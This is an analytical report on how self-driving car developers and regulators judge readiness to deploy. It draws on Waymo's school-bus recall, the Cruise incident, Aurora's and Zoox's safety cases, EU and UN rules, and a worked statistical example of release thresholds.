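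The first known case of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus was on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency's file, cites media reports as the reason. By then Waymo's engineers were also looking into a rise in such events. They wrote a fix, which Waymo installed on all affected cars between November 5 and 17 after what it called "successful validation". The filing doesn't describe the tests. In December Waymo recalled the software on all 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

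The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The school district reported another Waymo violation two days later.

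In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's had documented six. Waymo said it had improved its cars' behavior and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny (2026) points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* that the total number of incidents is hidden in the public version of NHTSA's filing and that the agency has not reached a finding.

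Neither side's figure shows how well the fix worked, because neither comes with a measure of exposure. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the period afterward was much longer. For example, if a fleet had 10 violations in the two months before a fix and 15 in the ten months after it, most of the violations would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by 70%. A lack of citations is equally hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a car is cited only if someone catches it. The later violations do show that the fix didn't solve the whole problem.

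The fault would have shown up in the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car leaves too early, reported separately for each software version. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation. A simulator can run that many quickly, but the buses, stop arms and surrounding traffic have to vary realistically. To cover cases like the one on January 12, the test also has to include the remote assistant. If cars request help in one encounter out of ten and assistants answer wrongly 2% of the time, the assistants alone cause two violations per 1,000 encounters.

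Crash metrics would not have revealed the problem. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, the 25 violations that the two school districts recorded would have caused an average of 0.025 injuries. That increase would be too small to detect in the record of a fleet with dozens of injury crashes a quarter, though few people would call the behavior acceptable.

### The same fault in every car

In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck while another vehicle was towing it. A repeated mistake like this is much less surprising from driverless cars than from two human drivers, because the cars run the same software and whatever caused the first car's error was still on the road when the second arrived.

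Waymo's recall filings show that its cars can share the same fault. Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles recalled for the school-bus fault had the defect. It gave the same percentage for the 1,212 vehicles in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). According to NHTSA's acknowledgment letter, that recall covered software that could make a car hit a roadway barrier. Adding cars to a fleet therefore adds miles, but the cars are not independent of one another in the way human drivers are.

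The zero-event rule assumes independent events, so clusters of crashes weaken it. Clustering affects Waymo's overall comparison much less. If all of the fleet's injury crashes came in pairs, there would still be about 90 separate pairs, and the interval for the 82% reduction would widen only from 79–85% to 78–86%. Clustering matters far more for rare events. If two of the three serious crashes had a common cause, there would be only two independent events.

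A repeated collision also tests how quickly a team responds. The team can measure this by recording the time from the first event of a new kind until it has restricted or repaired every car, and the number of further events in between. In the school-bus case, 44 days passed between the first known event and the start of the repair. Installing the new software across the fleet then took 12 days. This is an advantage of shared software, since nobody can retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. After the first collision with a towed vehicle, a temporary rule to keep well clear of tow trucks might have prevented the second.

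### Harm after the first impact

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one crash. According to Teoh and colleagues, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably injured her further. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash.

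A collision count records one crash whether the car stops at once or drags the person it hit. Classifying crashes by their worst injury, as Waymo does, distinguishes the two cases only if the dragging moves the injury into a higher category. If the first impact was already serious, the record looks the same either way.

Simulated tests can miss this kind of harm simply because the run ends at the first contact, before the policy's next action. The right response depends on what the car has hit. After a light scrape with another car, it is often sensible to move out of traffic, but the car has to stay still if a person may be under or against it. A team can test this by continuing the simulation after contact and measuring how far the car moves, how long it takes to stop, and how often it fails to recognize that it has hit a person. These tests should include crashes that the policy didn't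 cause, because even a policy that almost never hits anyone by itself may have to respond when another driver pushes someone into the car's path.

Outsiders also can't conclude much from Cruise's crash record without knowing its mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. They judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in nine. If Cruise's cars had driven 10 million miles in that period, their crash rate would have been about the same as that of human drivers, and if they had driven 5 million, it would have been twice as high. Companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, so the study couldn't calculate a rate for Cruise or for Zoox, another robotaxi company.

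Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. They also want one record per crash, the same injury scale that police use, and an end to fully redacted descriptions. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report the most minor incidents. This brings the federal data closer to police records, but a rate based on all reported incidents can now fall in mid-2025 even if the driving didn't change.

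### Harm without a crash

If a driverless car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, the crash rates above don't include the delay. A power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 led to delays of this kind.

HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that Waymo's cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. They blocked streets, and one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. This was another failure that many cars shared, because the same outage affected them all at once. A simulation with one tested car would probably have shown a cautious stop and no collision. To show streets blocked across the city, a simulation would have to include the whole fleet, with many cars sending requests for help at the same time.

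Stopping is the usual fallback when a driving policy can't handle a situation, and it scores well on collision metrics. To measure the harm it causes, a team can record how often its cars delay emergency responders and for how long. It should report the longest delays as well as the average. Twenty delays of two minutes add up to the same total as one of 40 minutes, but the consequences for a patient or a burning building may be very different. The most informative rate is per encounter with an emergency vehicle or scene, because a fleet that drives mostly at quiet times has fewer chances to delay responders.

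### How much a good average proves

Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge this technology by data over millions of miles, not by a single incident or viral video. He is right when the question is whether Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers on the same streets. The crash table implies that Waymo's cars had about 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A new fault would have to cause 3.1 injury crashes per million miles to cancel that benefit, and no known fault comes close to that rate.

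The same record is much less reassuring about failures that haven't happened yet. If a kind of failure has never occurred in 271.3 million miles, the zero-event rule puts its rate below one per 90 million miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet could still have about two such failures a year. Even that bound holds only if the software and driving conditions stay the same, and the school-bus fault came with a software update.

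The average also covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas, though Waymo's cars now drive elsewhere too. In April 2026, according to HeadTopics, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road after detecting that the water might be too deep. That spring, Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks, including on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. San Antonio and the freeways are both outside Waymo's comparison, so the 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't apply to either.

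## How developers and regulators decide that a system is ready

The United States has no federal performance standards for automated driving, so the developer largely decides when a driverless car is ready (Axios, *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). Waymo, Aurora and Zoox have all published accounts of how they decide, but these describe the procedure in much more detail than the thresholds a system must meet.

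### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo reviews each release candidate against the twelve criteria that Favarò and colleagues set out in 2025. The company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle models, according to *Safe to Deploy*, a summary on its website.

| Criterion | What Waymo reviews |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and the measures against them |
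| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Test results for each written requirement, and the risk from requirements without a pass |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of an attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
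| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores on groups of scenarios, and violations per mile or successes per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | The causes of software bugs, and the worst harm each could plausibly do |
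| Risk management | Known risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet, and the ability to suspend service |

Some of these criteria measure driving, and others measure whether staff have finished a task. For example, a candidate meets the criterion on software bugs once engineers have dealt with every bug in scope. That is worth requiring, but it gives reviewers no information about undiscovered bugs.

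Two of the criteria, impeded progress and rules of the road, cover harms that crash rates leave out, such as stalling at dark traffic lights and passing a stopped school bus. Even so, the software release behind the school-bus violations reached the whole fleet in 2025, presumably after a review of this kind. A criterion for a type of failure doesn't ensure that the tests include the situation that triggers it.

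Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first decide which metrics can be combined into an overall residual risk. Waymo bases its own targets on the expertise of the people involved in the assessment, and sets or reconfirms them before each evaluation cycle. The "hillclimbing" metrics are background information for the reviewers. New criteria often start that way and become part of the formal review later.

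No criterion takes priority over the others. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom leads to a finding of unreasonable risk, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. This flexibility makes the chance of a false pass hard to calculate. Suppose a policy whose collision rate is exactly at the limit passes the collision-rate test 5% of the time, and reviewers excuse one failure in ten because everything else looks good. The policy then gets through 14.5% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), nearly three times as often as with the test alone. If it had to meet every target, it would get through at most 5% of the time.

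At Waymo, three levels of staff share the decision. Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes its targets and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and the release after it. Another team writes the safety case, the structured argument that this process works as intended. Waymo keeps that team apart from the method owners to reduce confirmation bias. Everyone involved is internal to the company.

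The board also decides how the company may use the release. It can exclude denser fog from the operational design domain, limit the software to part of the fleet at first, cap the fleet's total mileage, and allow fewer miles in a city where conditions are less certain. A mileage cap limits the number of crashes but not the crash rate. If the board expects 0.5 injury crashes per million miles but the true rate is 2, the fleet would average 2 injury crashes under a cap of 1 million miles and 100 under a cap of 50 million. An approval therefore applies to a fleet of a certain size in certain places, and doubling the mileage calls for a new decision even if the software stays the same.

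### Testing against a model of an attentive driver

Waymo's collision avoidance tests rely heavily on simulation. In each test, another road user starts a conflict, for instance by running a red light, and the policy has to brake or swerve in time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo sets the pass mark. The company compares the policy with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Waymo was already using a simulated reference driver, with response times and braking based on data from real drivers, when it published *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

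One part of the NIEON model determines how long the driver takes to respond, and another determines how the driver brakes or steers. For each scenario, Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best outcome. A real driver has to choose without knowing which will work. The model also never looks away from the road, while Kusano and colleagues say every human driver sometimes does. When researchers reconstructed fatal crashes and replaced the driver who had to respond with the model, the risk of serious injury fell by 84%.

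Waymo takes its scenarios from human crashes and near-crashes, its own test driving and its engineers' knowledge of the system. It has staged many of them on a test track, recorded the sensor data and built simulations from the recordings, so it can test a new software version within several weeks. It increasingly generates the sensor data artificially, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage.

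The scenarios are grouped by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. Within a group, a scenario counts for the policy if the policy does better than the model, against it if the policy does worse, and not at all if they do equally well. The comparison considers both whether a collision occurs and how likely it is to injure someone.

Suppose a group contains 200 scenarios with cyclists. Only the policy avoids a collision in 30 of them, only the model does in 10, and the outcomes are the same in the other 160. The policy is ahead by 20, so it passes if the minimum score is zero, even though it hits the cyclist in 10 scenarios where an attentive person would have avoided a collision. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require a policy to beat the model in every variation. They use narrow groups so that good results with cars can't offset poor results with cyclists.

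The tests don't give a crash rate, because Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur. They also begin when a conflict already exists, so they don't show how often the policy's own driving causes one. For example, a policy that often brakes for no reason could respond perfectly in every scenario and still have more rear-end collisions than a human driver.

A reference driver makes it possible to judge a system on each scenario, however rare. Kusano and colleagues point out that ISO's standard 34502, on scenario-based testing, describes two ways to set an objective. A developer can limit how often hazardous behavior occurs, or require the system to prevent any crash that a competent and careful driver would prevent. Kusano and colleagues want both, because a limit on the overall rate reveals little about performance in any one scenario, and results from single scenarios don't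 give the overall risk.

### Predicted collision rates

To calculate an overall collision rate, Waymo counts both collisions that happened and collisions that probably would have happened if a trained operator on board had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) uses this method. When an operator took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. If the simulated car touched anything, they added a predicted contact to the record. Without this step, dangerous software would look safe because alert operators prevented its collisions.

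In a hypothetical example, a test fleet drives 2 million supervised miles and has one injury crash. The operators take over more than 400 times, and the simulator predicts that three of those cases would otherwise have ended in an injury crash. Including those three raises the rate from 0.5 to a predicted 2 injury crashes per million miles. If the simulator identifies only half of the injury crashes that the operators prevented, they prevented six, and the rate without takeovers is 3.5 per million miles.

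This method relies less on the simulator than a fully simulated drive does. The traffic is real until the operator takes over, so the mix of situations matches what the fleet encounters where it drives, and the simulator has to be accurate only for the next few seconds. But those seconds are difficult to simulate because they depend on how other people would have reacted to something the car never did.

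Waymo's current forecast also includes near collisions and data from earlier releases. According to Favarò and colleagues, the reviewers compare the forecast with an adjusted human benchmark at each severity level and check whether any part of the performance is worse than in previous releases. Data from earlier releases add many miles to the forecast, but they can't reveal a fault introduced in the new release.

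### How Aurora and Zoox decide

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, bases its decision about readiness on a safety case that it divides into separate claims. Aurora (2022) reported about 200 claims for trucks with an operator and almost 500 for trucks without one. For each claim, the company decides early what evidence would be enough. Teams then collect that evidence, and dedicated assessors can demand more before they close the claim. Aurora says it will not start driverless operation until the safety case is closed.

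Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* reports that the company's "Autonomy Readiness Measure" stood at 97% by the end of October 2024. The figure tracks progress toward closing the safety case and isn't a probability that the truck is safe. If all claims counted equally, about 15 out of 500 would have been open, but one open claim about braking could matter more than 50 closed ones about training and record-keeping.

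As part of its evidence, Aurora simulated fatal crashes from 2018 to 2022 that involved human-driven heavy trucks on its first route, between Dallas and Houston. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) covers 29 cases in which its software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. In simulation, the software prevented all 29. If these were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that the software would prevent at least 90% of such crashes. As with Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes, the result doesn't cover crashes that only the software would cause.

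Aurora's leaders, including chief executive Chris Urmson, review the evidence again before the final decision. The company planned to start with one truck without a load, then carry freight with a single truck, and then expand.

In early 2026, Aurora hired the consultancy Edge Case to review its safety case. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose itself. After three months, it concluded that the case was well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. Its announcement doesn't give the sample size, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. If Edge Case had drawn 60 of 500 claims at random and found them all sound, as many as 22 of the 500 could still be unsound at 95% confidence. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, also sits on Edge Case's board, although the company says he has no part in selecting projects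 or influencing reports. A paid review by a firm with such ties is better than no review, but it is less independent than a regulator's inspection.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, mainly uses the estimated number of miles its cars drive per collision, per injury and per death (Zoox, 2026, *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*). The company updates the estimate before every safety-relevant change to its software, vehicles or operations, and makes the change only if the estimate meets the target. The estimate covers mistakes by the driving software, faults in the vehicle, and errors by the staff who advise the cars remotely.

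To combine these sources of risk, one has to add event rates, because miles per event don't add up. In an invented example:

| Source of risk | Miles per injury event | Injury events per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 2 million | 0.5 |
| Vehicle faults | 10 million | 0.1 |
| Operations and remote staff | 5 million | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.25 million | 0.8 |

This system meets a target of at most one injury event per million miles. But the total is no more reliable than its least certain part. If the company has underestimated the risk from its operations by a factor of three, the total is 1.2 events per million miles, and the system should have failed.

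To test its driving software, Zoox searches simulated scenarios for likely collisions and weights the results by how often its fleet encounters such situations. It also replays recorded drives through the new software. It then tests that software on the road in ordinary vehicles fitted with its equipment, because the robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals for a safety driver. These road tests check the software's decisions better than they check how the robotaxi brakes and steers.

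Zoox bases its target on American crash data, adjusted for the speeds of the roads it uses, and aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that the company doesn't define "significantly" or publish the figure its fleet currently reaches. Readers can therefore examine the method but can't tell how strict it is.

Qi Hommes, the vice president in charge of this work, told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving had given the company quite high confidence in its predictions. At the human rates from the previous section, 3 million miles would produce about 11 injury crashes but only 0.07 fatal ones. That mileage is enough to detect a large error in a forecast of injuries, but not of deaths.

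Zoox also acknowledges that its main number isn't enough for rare situations. It keeps a separate set of simulated emergencies in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a typical human driver. Three weeks before it published the framework, the company recalled all 105 of its robotaxis after one drove into a fire scene in Las Vegas without detecting the heavy smoke. Smoke-filled streets are so rare that a policy could handle them badly with almost no effect on its miles per event.

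### What the rules require

European Union Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The criterion is not binding, and manufacturers may use other metrics if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

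Because the figure is per hour, the number of deaths it allows per mile depends on speed. It allows 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles for a vehicle that averages 25 mph, which is a little over a third of the American rate in the RAND report. It allows 0.17 for a truck that averages 60 mph. Topan and colleagues at NVIDIA put the human rate at one death per 1 million to 10 million hours, depending on the region. They say that developers often make the target about ten times stricter, or one death per 10 million to 100 million hours, to allow for impaired driving and other uncertainties. The European figure is at the lenient end of that range.

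The zero-event rule requires 30 million hours of driving without a death to support the European figure. RAND's fleet of 100 cars would need 34 years. At 25 mph, Waymo's fleet, which drives 50 million miles a quarter, would still need almost four years. A manufacturer can't provide this evidence before approval, so most of its case has to come from simulation, less severe events and arguments about the design.

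The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems sets requirements for the credibility of simulated evidence. Topan and colleagues organize NVIDIA's evidence around clause 7.2.1 of that regulation and a related annex on driver assistance. The developer first states what it will use the simulator for, what it assumes, and how much harm a simulator error could do. It documents the data, staff and software versions behind each result. It checks the code for mistakes, compares the simulator's output with physical measurements, and estimates the remaining uncertainty. It then has to decide whether the simulator is suitable for one particular claim.

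To compare simulation with the road, NVIDIA reruns a recorded drive in simulation with the same vehicle build, software version and sensor inputs. Any difference between the two outcomes measures the reality gap. The check works only for what the car did on that drive, because if a new software version brakes earlier or chooses another lane, no recording shows what would have happened next. Topan and colleagues include goodness-of-fit criteria in the required evidence but give no general value for them, so a regulator would still have to judge whether the developer's choice is strict enough.

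China has a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect in July 2027.

In the United States, NHTSA expects to have the first federal safety standards for automated driving ready before President Trump leaves office, according to *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Until then, the agency acts mainly through exemptions, reporting requirements and recalls. On July 29, 2026, it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years, although they lack the human controls that existing rules require. NHTSA found the vehicle to be as safe as one that meets the waived rules.

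That finding was about the vehicle's equipment. For the driving, NHTSA relies on supervision after release. Zoox has to report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States. The agency can change the conditions or withdraw the exemption. Zoox also needs state and local approval to charge fares.

San Francisco has proposed issuing permits in stages, with numerical limits. In a hypothetical version, a company could first drive 1 million miles and move to the second stage if it had at most two injury crashes. In that stage, it could drive 5 million miles and expand further if it had at most eight injury crashes.

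| True injury crashes per million miles | Chance of passing stage one | Chance of passing stage two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 93% |
| 3 | 42% | 4% |

The first stage is too short to identify the more dangerous policy reliably, but the mileage cap limits that policy's expected harm to three injury crashes. The policy almost always fails the second stage, but the expected harm there is up to 15 more injury crashes. Waymo's board already uses mileage caps in a similar way. Under a public permit, however, the company couldn't raise the cap by itself, and everyone would know the limits in advance. The city would also have to decide whether a software update sends a company back to the first stage. Without that rule, the second stage may test a different policy from the first, but the rule would give companies a reason to delay repairs.

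### One number, many criteria, or limits for each group

The best reason for a single target is that it can force a company to reject a system. If the company publishes a limit before the evaluation and a candidate system misses it, managers can't argue that strong results elsewhere make up for the miss. Adding up all the risks also shows where a repair would help most. In the invented example above, halving the software's risk would prevent 0.25 injury events per million miles, while eliminating all vehicle faults would prevent only 0.1.

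Favarò and colleagues reply that nobody can currently put a number on every source of risk and add them up. A developer may have thousands of simulated cut-ins to estimate one part of the total but only expert judgment for another, such as the chance of a cyberattack. The sum looks precise but may depend mostly on the expert judgment. They think several methods with different weaknesses give a more complete assessment, and that people have to judge the results together. The school-bus violations support this view because they would hardly have changed any estimate of injuries per mile.

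Under that approach, outsiders can't distinguish good judgment from leniency. Because the targets are secret and no criterion is decisive, they can't identify a result that would clearly have required Waymo to reject a candidate. Waymo's main safeguards are that it fixes the targets in advance and assigns the methods, the recommendation and the final decision to different people. A company could add a stricter safeguard and still use judgment by letting reviewers reject a candidate that meets all its targets but never approve one that misses any. Reviewers could still act on a worrying recording, and their discretion couldn't increase the chance of a false pass.

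A third view is that even an accurate average isn't enough if the system moves risk from some people to others. Topan and colleagues call this risk transfer. They take an example from Philip Koopman's book *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, in which a system is safer overall than human drivers, but most of its accidents involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Such a system would make roads more dangerous for road workers while making them safer for other people.

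A driving policy can lower the overall injury crash rate while raising it for one group of road users. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, of which 0.4 involve pedestrians, and a driving policy has 1.0, of which 0.8 involve pedestrians. The policy has 75% fewer injury crashes but injures pedestrians twice as often. Most of the benefit goes to people in vehicles, while pedestrians face a higher risk that they never agreed to.

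The strongest objection is that a rule against making any group worse off could keep this policy off the road, even though the policy would prevent three injury crashes per million miles. There are also endless ways to divide people into groups. If a regulator tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look worse, even if the policy is as safe as human drivers for all of them. Small groups also provide too little data. If one human injury crash in 1,000 involves a pedestrian in a high-visibility vest, the benchmark is one such crash per 250 million miles, and the zero-event rule requires 750 million miles without one.

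These objections weigh against comparing crash rates for every conceivable group, but not against protecting a few groups that the developer or regulator names in advance. Waymo assesses vulnerable road users separately, although Favarò and colleagues describe that assessment as qualitative. A company also rarely has to choose between full release and none, since it can keep the policy out of busy pedestrian areas until it has repaired the fault. For small groups, measuring failures per encounter takes far less driving than measuring crash rates. If a policy detects the pedestrian in all of 3,000 varied, realistic encounters with people in high-visibility vests, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 in encounters like those.

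## A worked set of thresholds for one release

A hypothetical robotaxi team wants to release one driving policy on the surface streets of one city. Its thresholds are illustrative, and a real team would need to set its own based on local crash statistics and its simulator's record.

### The sealed evaluation

The team's limit is one injury crash per million miles on the road. It allows ten sealed evaluations, each on freshly generated miles that no engineer has seen. It accepts a 5% chance that a policy with a crash rate at the limit passes any of the ten. Divided equally, that is 0.5% per evaluation, so the zero-event rule requires −ln(0.005) ≈ 5.3 times one million miles, or 5.3 million miles, without an injury crash. Because the simulator may miss two in three injury crashes, the team triples the distance to 15.9 million simulated miles.

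A policy with one injury crash per 50 million simulated miles passes this test 73% of the time. One with a crash every 10 million simulated miles passes only 20% of the time, although its road rate of 0.3 per million is well within the limit. A longer test would reject fewer policies that meet the limit. If the team allowed up to 18 crashes in 100 million simulated miles, a policy at half the limit would pass 69% of the time instead of 7%, and the chance of a false pass would still be below 0.5%. But at 25 mph, a thousand simulators running in real time would need five and a half months to cover 100 million miles, compared with nearly four weeks for 15.9 million, so this team chooses the shorter test. A team with a much faster simulator should choose the longer one.

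### Guard thresholds

A candidate must also pass four guard thresholds in simulation. The first is for progress. Average speed depends on traffic, so the team requires the policy to average at least 90% of human drivers' speed in each of light, medium and heavy traffic. Suppose people average 24 mph in light traffic and 10 mph in heavy traffic, and 70% of driving hours are light and the rest heavy. A policy that averages 24 and 6 mph would average 18.6 mph overall, which is 94% of the human average of 19.8 mph. It would pass a 90% limit on the overall average, even though it drives at only 60% of human speed in heavy traffic.

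Average speed also does not show occasional long stops. Favarò and colleagues use separate target rates for improper stops near fast roads and for delays to other vehicles. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), proposes allowing up to 5,000 stops of over two minutes per million miles for entry to a driverless pilot, but only 125 for entry to the last commercial stage. The team uses the limit of 125 for its road stages.

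The limit for hard braking is two events per 100 miles. A car that often brakes hard risks rear-end crashes, and its policy may be detecting hazards late. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) reports two to three hard brakes per 100 miles on local roads in Virginia and California, from cars using Google's Android Auto. It doesn't give the deceleration that counts as hard, so the team has to measure human drivers with its own definition. A policy can also lower this count by failing to brake when it should, so the team also needs a limit on near misses.

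That limit is 40 near misses per 100,000 miles, and how the team defines a near miss matters as much as the number. In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources and concluded that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict. Ordinary time to collision suits one car following another, but vehicles on crossing paths need a two-dimensional version. For pedestrians, analysts can use post-encroachment time, the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. For this release, the team counts a near miss when time to collision between vehicles falls below 1.5 seconds, or when post-encroachment time with a pedestrian or cyclist falls below one second.

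The last safeguard is that no scenario group may get worse, because retraining can fix one fault and cause another. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's test facility for self-driving cars, calls this the "seesaw problem" in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026).

The team sorts its scenarios into 20 groups and runs the new candidate and the best earlier one on the same 5,000 fresh scenarios in each. If the new candidate is worse in a group at the 5% significance level, the team tests both again on 5,000 more scenarios from that group and rejects the new candidate only if it is worse again. When the two candidates are equally good, the new one will look worse in an average of one group in the first round, but the team has about a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it after both rounds. The team can still miss a small decline in performance.

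### When to end training, and when to give up

Training should end when it no longer produces measurable gains. After each cycle, the team drives 20 million development miles in simulation and counts all collisions, including minor scrapes. If there are about 200, chance alone can make two equally good versions differ by about 20%, which would hide a 5% improvement from one cycle to the next. The team therefore compares each version with the one from five cycles earlier, because 5% gains compound to 23% over five cycles. It ends training when this comparison shows no statistically clear gain. The comparison detects a 23% gain only about two times in three, so a team that can run more development miles should do so.

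The team may submit the final version to a sealed evaluation, but a plateau isn't evidence that the policy is good enough. If it isn't good enough, University of Michigan Engineering suggests a new network architecture or different training data. The Michigan researchers chose new data and report that training on near misses as well as crashes improved safety performance by 90%. A team that does the same should trust its near-miss guard less, as with any guard metric that becomes part of training.

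If all ten sealed evaluations fail, the campaign ends without a release. If each candidate averaged one crash per 10 million simulated miles, there would be a 90% chance of at least one passing, so ten failures are good evidence of a real problem. The team then has to make a substantial change, such as a new architecture or a smaller operational design domain.

A second campaign of ten evaluations gets half the first one's error allowance, or 2.5%, which raises the distance per evaluation to 18.0 million simulated miles. If the team keeps halving the allowance for each new campaign, the total chance of a false pass stays below 10% however many campaigns it runs, but the team must then report 10% as its limit instead of 5%.

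### The first miles on the road

A policy that passes starts with 100,000 driverless miles. At the limit rate, the expected number of injury crashes over that distance is 0.1. Even if none occurs, the upper bound on the rate is still 30 per million miles, so this stage limits harm but provides little evidence of safety. SFCTA likewise distinguishes "risk management" from "proof-of-safety", and says its framework is mainly about risk management.

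| Stage | Total driverless miles | Injury crashes allowed in total | Expected at the limit rate | 95% upper bound after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 30 per million |
| 2 | 1 million | 0 | 1 | 3 per million |
| 3 | 4.74 million | 1 | 4.7 | 1 per million |

Road driving alone supports the limit only in the third stage. If the true rate were 10 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would average one in the first 100,000 miles and 47 in 4.74 million, so stopping a bad policy in the early stages would prevent most of the harm it would cause.

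Any injury crash in the first stage halts the rollout. If the policy has one injury crash per 50 million miles in simulation and three times that rate on the road, as forecast, the chance of an injury crash in this stage is 0.6%. If it has three per million miles on the road, the chance is 26%. A single injury crash is therefore a good reason to doubt the forecast, even if another driver caused it.

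One crash is much weaker evidence when crashes of that type are more common. SFCTA tested its framework on simulated data for an invented operator, which had one property-damage crash in its first 309,000 driverless miles. That put its rate at 324 per 100 million miles, above the limit of 132, which is the national average for human drivers. The framework gave the operator provisional status, which requires its rate to fall every quarter. An operator that matched the human average would have at least one such crash in that distance a third of the time, so provisional status is a suitable response and revoking the permit would be too severe.

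SFCTA would also restrict the pilot to evenings, mainly residential areas, and speeds up to 25 mph. These restrictions reduce harm, but when the team opens a new district or raises the top speed, it should count those miles separately.

### What near misses can add

Counting near misses makes the first stage more informative because, according to University of Michigan Engineering, they are a thousand times as frequent as crashes in simulated tests. Suppose the simulator forecasts 40 near misses per 100,000 miles for the released policy, and the team halts the rollout if it counts 60 or more in the first stage. The team would then halt the rollout 0.2% of the time if the forecast is right, and 99% of the time if the true rate is twice the forecast.

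For a fair comparison, the team has to measure near misses equally well in simulation and on the road. The simulator provides every position exactly. Salah and colleagues point out that on the road, recorded paths can be unstable because vehicles are hidden from view or tracking software mistakes one road user for another. These errors can produce false near misses, so people should review the recordings before the team attributes near misses to the policy.

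Turning near misses into a crash rate is harder because the team also has to know how often a near miss leads to a crash, as with the unjustified braking in the ISO example. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method that estimates the near-miss rate and the chance that a near miss leads to a crash separately, then adds up the two error allowances. With 40 near misses in 100,000 miles, the team can be 97.5% confident that the near-miss rate is below 545 per million miles. It also has to show with 97.5% confidence that at most one near miss in 545 leads to an injury crash. That takes about 2,000 near misses without an injury crash, or 5 million miles, while the zero-event rule needs 3.0 million. The method saves driving only if the second estimate comes from other data, such as earlier versions of the policy. In that case, the team has to argue that the new policy's near misses are no more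 dangerous than those in the other data.

#### How well near misses predict crashes

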